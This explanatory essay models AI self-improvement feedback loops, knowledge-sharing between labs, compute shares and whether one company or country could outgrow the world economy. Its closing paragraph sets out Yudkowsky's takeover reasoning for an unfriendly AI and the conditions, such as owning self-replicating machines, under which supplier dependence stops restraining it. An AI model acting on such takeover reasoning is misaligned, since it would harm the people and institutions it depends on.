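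Acceleration could begin and then stall. Suppose training involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even making that process free would only halve the total cost, doubling efficiency. AI researchers may also run short of data or of computers for experiments. Better methods may help much only in larger models, as the results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest. AI might also improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as speeding up code, while its judgement about which research to pursue improves more slowly.

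Two of the paper's authors describe these estimates as very loose and a first draft in a note published by METR (2026). They are least sure about the effect of better AI on the pace of research. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The speed of progress is a poor guide to the strength of the self-improvement loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a version of *k* that compares the feedback from AI with the rate at which research gets harder. This *k* can pass 1 before anyone notices progress accelerating, because the first few rounds of self-improvement add little. Progress can also be very fast while *k* is below 1, if companies are hiring more researchers and buying more computers.

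### Accelerating is not the same as outrunning everyone

A self-improvement loop strong enough to keep one project accelerating won't necessarily put it ahead, because its competitors can run the same loop. Suppose a sealed project has 10% of the world's research effort and computers, and everyone else shares what they learn. If λ is 1, the others add knowledge nine times as fast from the same starting point. The loop doesn't change that ratio, so the project takes nine times as long to reach any given level of knowledge and must still be nine times as productive to keep up.

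Self-improvement can even increase the disadvantage of isolation if both sides have it. If φ is −2 and neither side uses AI researchers, the rest of the world eventually gets about 2.1 times as far as the sealed project. If both sides use them, each side's knowledge also adds to its own research effort, and the rest of the world gets 3 times as far.

If nobody else had the loop, the project could eventually overtake them, but it might take a very long time. Suppose its knowledge initially grows by 10% a year with λ + φ at 1.5, while everyone else's grows at a constant 90% a year. In the equation, the project's knowledge becomes infinite after 20 years, but it passes the others only about a day before then. The others would have had nearly 20 years to build their own loop. A small sealed project therefore needs an extremely long head start or a far better loop than anyone else's.

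For a one-way project, the result is quite different. It starts with everything the others publish and uses its own loop to add secret discoveries to that. The earlier equation for its lead still applies, with λ + φ in place of φ:

r = 1 + s · r^(λ+φ)

As before, *r* is the project's knowledge divided by everyone else's, and *s* is how much knowledge the project would add for each unit the others add if they all had the same knowledge. When λ + φ is 2, this equation is quadratic and has no real solution if *s* is more than a quarter, so the lead grows without limit instead of settling at a fixed level. A project with one-fifth of the world's research effort and no productivity advantage has an *s* of a quarter.

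| λ + φ | Share of world effort needed to pull away | Eventual lead with 10% of world effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 13% |
| 1.2 | 37% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 13% |
| 2 | 20% | 15% |

These figures assume that λ is 1, that the project's secrets never leak or overlap with anyone else's discoveries, and that its competitors share everything with one another. A project with only 10% of world effort gets a modest lead even from a strong loop. A larger project can pull away from everyone else even if they have the same kind of loop, and the stronger the loop, the smaller the share of world effort it needs. It needs an even smaller share if its competitors also keep secrets from one another.

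Leaks would prevent this if they were fast enough. Suppose λ + φ is 2 and a follower is always four months behind. The leader's knowledge is then inversely proportional to the time left before the equation makes it infinite. With a year to go, the leader has a third more knowledge than the follower. With four months to go it has twice as much, and with one month to go it has five times as much. To keep the lead at a third, the lag would have to shrink in proportion to the time left, from four months with a year to go to ten days with one month to go.

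No real project would follow the equation all the way, because training runs and experiments can't become infinitely short. But the gap could widen a great deal before that limit mattered. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between companies could turn into large differences in power. Forethought expects self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely when a rival is a few months behind.

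## Whether one company could be the largest pool

A company that shares no knowledge with outsiders still shares it internally. If the company is big enough and its rivals struggle to use one another's work, it could be the world's largest knowledge pool. The fifth premise, that the largest pool spans many organisations, would then be false, and a single firm would gain the advantages that Hanson expected from sharing.

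Suppose one company does 30% of the world's AI research and seven rivals do 10% each. Everyone in the large company can use whatever their colleagues discover, while each rival can use all of its own discoveries but only a fraction *u* of the other rivals'. If λ is 1, so that nobody duplicates anyone else's work, each rival gains usable knowledge in proportion to 10 + 60*u*. If the large company is sealed, it gains 30, so it has the larger pool whenever *u* is less than a third. If it is one-way and can also use a fraction *u* of what its rivals discover, it gains 30 + 70*u* and is ahead whatever *u* is.

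Human companies rarely share knowledge internally as well as this example assumes, because people forget, leave and misunderstand one another. A company staffed by copies of one AI model might come much closer to this level of sharing. The copies have the same weights, so they hold what they have learned in the same form.

### A company made of copies

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, described such a company in his early 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. He assumed AI that can do basically anything a person can, and asked what would change if every worker and manager were a copy of it. He was only 25% sure his description was roughly right.

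He begins by arguing that companies can't hire enough outstanding people, but could copy an AI with an outstanding engineer's skill and judgement as many times as they could pay for the computers to run it. Copying would make skills as easy to reproduce as Romer's designs. It would also justify much more expensive training, since a $1 billion course spread over a million copies would cost $1,000 per copy. A company could duplicate whole teams that had worked well together and set them to work on a thousand projects at once.

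Management would change as well. The chief executive of Google can't follow everything that 200,000 employees do and has to rely on summaries. Patel imagined replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive, which would all have the same goals and could review every piece of work. A central AI would absorb what the copies had learned, through written summaries, shared internal states or direct changes to its weights, and he expected "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

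Patel supported this with Henrich's view that larger and better-connected populations produce more innovations. The evidence from human societies is weaker than Patel suggested, and some of it indicates that too much connection reduces variety.

Patel also asked why there would be any other companies. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because organising work internally can cost less than repeatedly finding and paying outsiders. If copies make internal coordination nearly free, firms should grow much larger. But Patel didn't think one firm would inevitably absorb the whole economy. A company's internal plans can drift from what people want, and profits and losses correct them. A company with no competitors or outside customers would lose that correction.

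### How many copies there are now

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to figures that the company published in September and Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.

Anthropic also rated its own AI research on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Claude "leads" 26% of the work (level AL4), up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic defines this level as the AI completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. On more than 90% of the research, including that 26%, Claude does at least large parts of the work under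 close direction. Claude did not work without people in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much the agents learn from one another. They also don't show how many of the 30,000 agents were copies of the same model, or how many agents Anthropic's competitors were running.

Thirty thousand agents also do not make discoveries 30,000 times as fast as one. If λ is 0.5, they are only about 173 times as fast. Copies may be especially likely to duplicate work, because they tend to try similar things when they start with the same problem and information. But one company can assign its agents different tasks more easily than rival firms can agree on who does what.

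People also limit the benefit of adding agents. Human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If checking used to take a tenth of a project's time and still takes just as long, the project can become at most ten times as fast, however quickly the agents do everything else.

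Anthropic does seem to be speeding up. METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the research but that it was hard to tell by how much. METR had also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Anthropic acted as a one-way project when it removed the causes of the acceleration from the published report, partly because they were commercially sensitive and partly to avoid giving others "a roadmap".

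### What identical copies can share

Copies of a model start with identical knowledge, but they don't automatically share what they find out later. Developers normally leave a model's weights fixed once training ends, so if an agent spends a day working out why an experiment failed, its weights don't change. The lesson exists only in the text the agent has been processing and in any notes it has written.

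The other agents can read those notes, but so could a competitor's model if it got hold of them. Identical weights therefore help little when agents pass on a new discovery through notes, which is the most common way. The company's advantage over a group of cooperating firms is mostly that it can let every agent read everything without worrying about who will profit.

Having the same weights matters more when a company's agents share knowledge in forms other than text, because identical models can exchange internal states directly, and copies trained on different subjects are easier to merge than unrelated models. The company can also train its next model on records of what thousands of agents did, so that one set of weights holds lessons from all of them. Patel's central AI would need something like this. But the company can do this only when it trains a new model, perhaps every few months,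 and that model may not learn the right lesson from a record of another agent's work. If agents could reliably update their weights as they worked, a company of copies would be a much more effective pool.

Identical copies also make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of fault one time in ten. If three reviewers' mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. Three copies that always miss the same faults will let it through one time in ten, so the second and third add nothing. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because language models choose their words with some randomness and the copies may have different information.

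The lack of variety could also hurt research, as it did in Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups, and thousands of copies with the same habits might be even more prone to this. A company could add variety by training several quite different models, but they would no longer have identical representations, so the company would lose part of what made it such a good pool.

### Dreams of self-sufficiency

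Even a company with the largest pool of AI knowledge would need a great deal from outsiders. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson argued that people habitually underestimate such dependence. He attributed this to our ancestors living in small tribes that made almost everything they used.

One of Hanson's examples was the self-sufficient space colony. A self-sufficient colony would be easier to build in Antarctica or under the sea, yet few people want to. Another was Drexler's proposed factory, a single device that would make things atom by atom and also handle its own quality control, waste and repairs. Hanson put the local AI takeoff in the same category. He wrote that advances in each part of the world depend on advances in all the others, so a small group is unlikely to take over everything through progress in one field. He accepted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but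 said that small groups that trade were also improving and remained far more capable.

Yudkowsky replied that there is a strong incentive to remove people from a process altogether. Automating one step helps only a little while people still perform the others, because the process can't run faster than they do. Anthropic's difficulty with code review is an example. He expected a gradual trend in which the remaining people would supervise larger and larger systems until, in some cases, nobody was left.

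Hanson answered that an automated factory doesn't have to make everything itself. Different groups could each automate the part they did best and trade with the others. Yudkowsky then pointed out that sending information cost almost nothing, yet ordinary computers did their own difficult calculations instead of passing them to distant specialised machines. Calculations that people did send elsewhere mostly went to large systems built from ordinary processors.

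Each was partly right about AI. People now routinely send difficult questions to distant data centres full of specialised chips, as Hanson's view would suggest. But the same general-purpose model answers questions about law, cooking and programming, so AI systems divide labour less than he expected.

Hanson's comparison of minds to cities also applies to a company of copies. Much of New York's value comes from how easily its many residents can deal with one another. Patel similarly cited the success of cities as evidence that slightly better communication between clever people is worth a lot. Yet no city has outgrown the rest of the world, and New York depends on other places for its food and most of its manufactured goods.

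A company of AIs would be much easier to reproduce than a city. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why exceptional corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that they consist of people, who can't be copied. A company of AIs could copy its entire staff, but each new agent would need more chips and electricity.

The company would also need chips for experiments. Denain and Wu, in an article for Epoch AI, describe how much computing AI companies do before they train the model they release. They test ideas at several scales, generate artificial data and train models they never release. Chips that are running agents aren't available for this work, so a company that doubled its number of agents without buying more chips might have more ideas but less computing power to test them.

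Data may be harder to get than chips. Patel expects knowledge and data about particular industries to become more valuable when labour is easy to copy. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or run AIs with the same skills, and still lack the millions of hours of driving data that Tesla used to train its self-driving system. Factories, hospitals and other businesses similarly hold much of the information an AI company would want. The company could have the largest pool of knowledge about building AI and still know less about most industries than the firms that work in them.

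### Shares of the world's computing power

If copies do the research, computing power limits how many researchers a company has. Epoch AI measures computing power by the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would provide the same capacity. The table gives the median estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and converts them to shares using two world totals from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if a chip takes three months to install, and about 12 million if it takes six.

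| Company | H100 equivalents | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% | 51% |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI estimated most of them from electricity use, spending and company reports, and its 90% range for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. The figures also include the computers that serve customers, which took up about half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025.

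No company was close to having more computing power than its rivals combined, but OpenAI had about 28% of the five companies' total. If computing power is a fair measure of research effort and we ignore everyone outside these companies, that is about the share at which a one-way project could pull away in the earlier calculation, with λ + φ at 1.5. That calculation assumed that the project's discoveries never leaked, whereas followers have recently been only months behind. It also favored the rivals by assuming that they shared everything with one another.

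Computing power may become much more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together used between 15% and 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and both have been growing faster than the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with a combined 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. Their combined share would be about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Even then, neither company would have half unless it outgrew the other.

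Such growth would soon depend on how fast the industry can make chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies were using most of the world's AI chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if total spending more than doubled every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

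OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. So does xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes the rival model Grok. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent an entire data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another. So a company can use a large share of the world's computing power without controlling it.

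### How long it would take to outgrow the world

Whether a company or country could come to dominate the world economy depends on its starting size and on how much faster it grows than everyone else. Suppose it produces 1% of world output and grows at a rate *g*, while the rest of the world grows at 3% a year. It starts out one ninety-ninth as large as the rest of the world and catches up after

ln(99) / (g − 0.03)

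years. The formula uses continuous rates, which compound at every moment, so a rate of 30% means growing by about 35% over a year, and a rate of 100% means growing about 2.7-fold. The table gives the number of years for several starting shares.

| Starting share of world output | g = 10% | g = 30% | g = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 26 | 7.1 |
| 1% | 66 | 17 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 31 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
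| 25% | 16 | 4.1 | 1.1 |

At the fastest rate, starting with 0.1% of the world economy instead of 10% delays the crossover by less than five years. But the table's figures depend on everybody else growing at only 3%. If they bought or copied enough of the leader's technology to grow at 20%, an actor that started with 1% and grew at 30% would reach the crossover in 46 years instead of 17.

The formula gives almost absurd results when applied to the recent growth rates of AI companies. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2025 and was approaching $45 billion a year by May 2026, or roughly 0.04% of world output. If it kept growing tenfold every year, it would equal the output of the rest of the world in about three and a half years. Growth could not continue at that rate for so long, because customers would run out of money to spend on AI well before then. Revenue also overstates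 a company's contribution to world output. Reported figures suggest that Anthropic was paying roughly half of its revenue to its computing suppliers, and economists count that part as the suppliers' output.

### Could one country do it?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers a different kind of growth, in which the growth rate rises. Today, a richer economy can't quickly produce more workers. If AI and robots did all the work, an economy could use its output to build more of them, which would increase output and allow it to build still more. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much. He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves out military intervention.

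In his simplest model, countries neither trade nor copy one another, and an economy's output at time *t* is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant that sets how fast growth accelerates. Growth is proportional to size, so an economy that starts twice as large grows twice as fast. In the formula its output becomes infinite in half the time. When it is halfway to that point, it is three times as large as the smaller economy, and when it is nine-tenths of the way there, it is 11 times as large. A small initial advantage can therefore become overwhelming without any difference in technology or skill. No real economy could follow the formula to the end, but Davidson thinks that output could eventually double in weeks.

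Trade changes this, because if Britain and the United States trade freely, their combined size determines how fast both grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow all the others combined. Davidson thinks leadership in AI might give the United States that much, because Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. He suggests a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (Multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight gives 73%.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could outgrow the rest as a bloc.

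Hanson's point about dependence leads to another objection, which is that no country can make everything it needs. Making advanced chips, for example, involves firms in many countries. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to reproduce the work of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third. He doesn't think this would necessarily stop a leader, since an economy that doubles at least once a year would soon recover. The leader could also reduce trade gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms.

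The arithmetic supports him only if fast growth continues after the break. An economy that lost two-thirds of its output would recover in just over a year at a continuous growth rate of 100%, compared with 37 years at 3%. But if chips had been driving its growth and it lost the machines it needed to make them, it couldn't keep growing at 100%.

Davidson considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. A leader has to discover things that its followers can copy, and it would be very hard to stop them from taking apart every exported chip or robot. American companies would also want to sell to other countries. AI is most useful in combination with factories, materials and people, most of which are outside the United States. American AI might therefore instruct workers in German factories to build better robots, which would leave Germany with both the robots and the means of making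 more.

He therefore thinks a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. An American-led bloc might attempt this against authoritarian countries by extending its existing restrictions on chip exports. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also attempt it.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that if AI took over the research, leaks would fall sharply because no human would know the important secrets, leaving nobody to bribe or hire away. The commenter thinks that even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it began AI self-improvement years, or perhaps months, ahead and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But keeping research inside a data centre wouldn't stop customers from studying the products.

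Davidson also considers whether fear of being left behind later would stop participants from forming a majority that outgrows the rest. If 51 of 100 equal participants formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Participants who foresaw this might refuse to join. But a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country could use its government to stop part of its economy from breaking away.

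A country could also make a temporary economic lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else combined. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources. His later podcast with Avi Parrack, summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's space launch capacity, which might allow the country to keep rivals out of space.

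### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson describes how a single company might outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental work, adjusted for quality.

The company would also need more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital. Davidson puts the total at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. Suppose the company acquired $1 trillion of equipment that could build more of itself, and had nine months before a competitor matched its AI. If the equipment doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion by then. Doubling once a year is closer to Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI reaches human level. At that rate, the equipment would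 take nearly nine years to reach $400 trillion, and the company would hold half the total only if nobody else built anything. Davidson later added that a company might have AI much better than human level by the time it began, which would make faster doubling more plausible.

A company is better coordinated than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that helped its competitors. But its own government could shut it down, and would have strong reasons to do so if the company's factories could also produce weapons. Davidson concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably wouldn't.

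### Why trade cuts both ways

For an AI company with few factories, trade is the quickest way to turn ideas into physical goods. It can use other people's machines, workers and materials straight away, and the revenue helps it buy more chips. Refusing to trade would protect its secrets but sacrifice much of its growth.

Every such relationship also gives the other party some power over the company. A cloud provider can decline to renew a contract, a chip manufacturer can serve a competitor first, and a government can block exports. Customers can learn from the company's products, as the dispute over distillation suggests. The company has power over them in return if they can't easily do without its AI. Davidson thinks a seller with no competitors could take most of the gains from trade. If several companies offered similar AI, more of the gains would go to the owners of factories and materials.

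Hanson thought it would be far better if firms developing brain emulations sought ordinary profits and let themselves depend on one another, expecting other firms to do the same. Yudkowsky doubted that this would restrain an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead. To illustrate its choice, he assigned a value of 10 to sharing technology and trading, and 1,000 to taking over the universe. But an AI that still relies on other people's chip factories and power stations can't simply take over, because attacking the owners might cut off its supplies. This protects the suppliers only while they are hard to replace, and they could lose that protection if they sold the AI a set of machines that can make everything it needs, including more machines.
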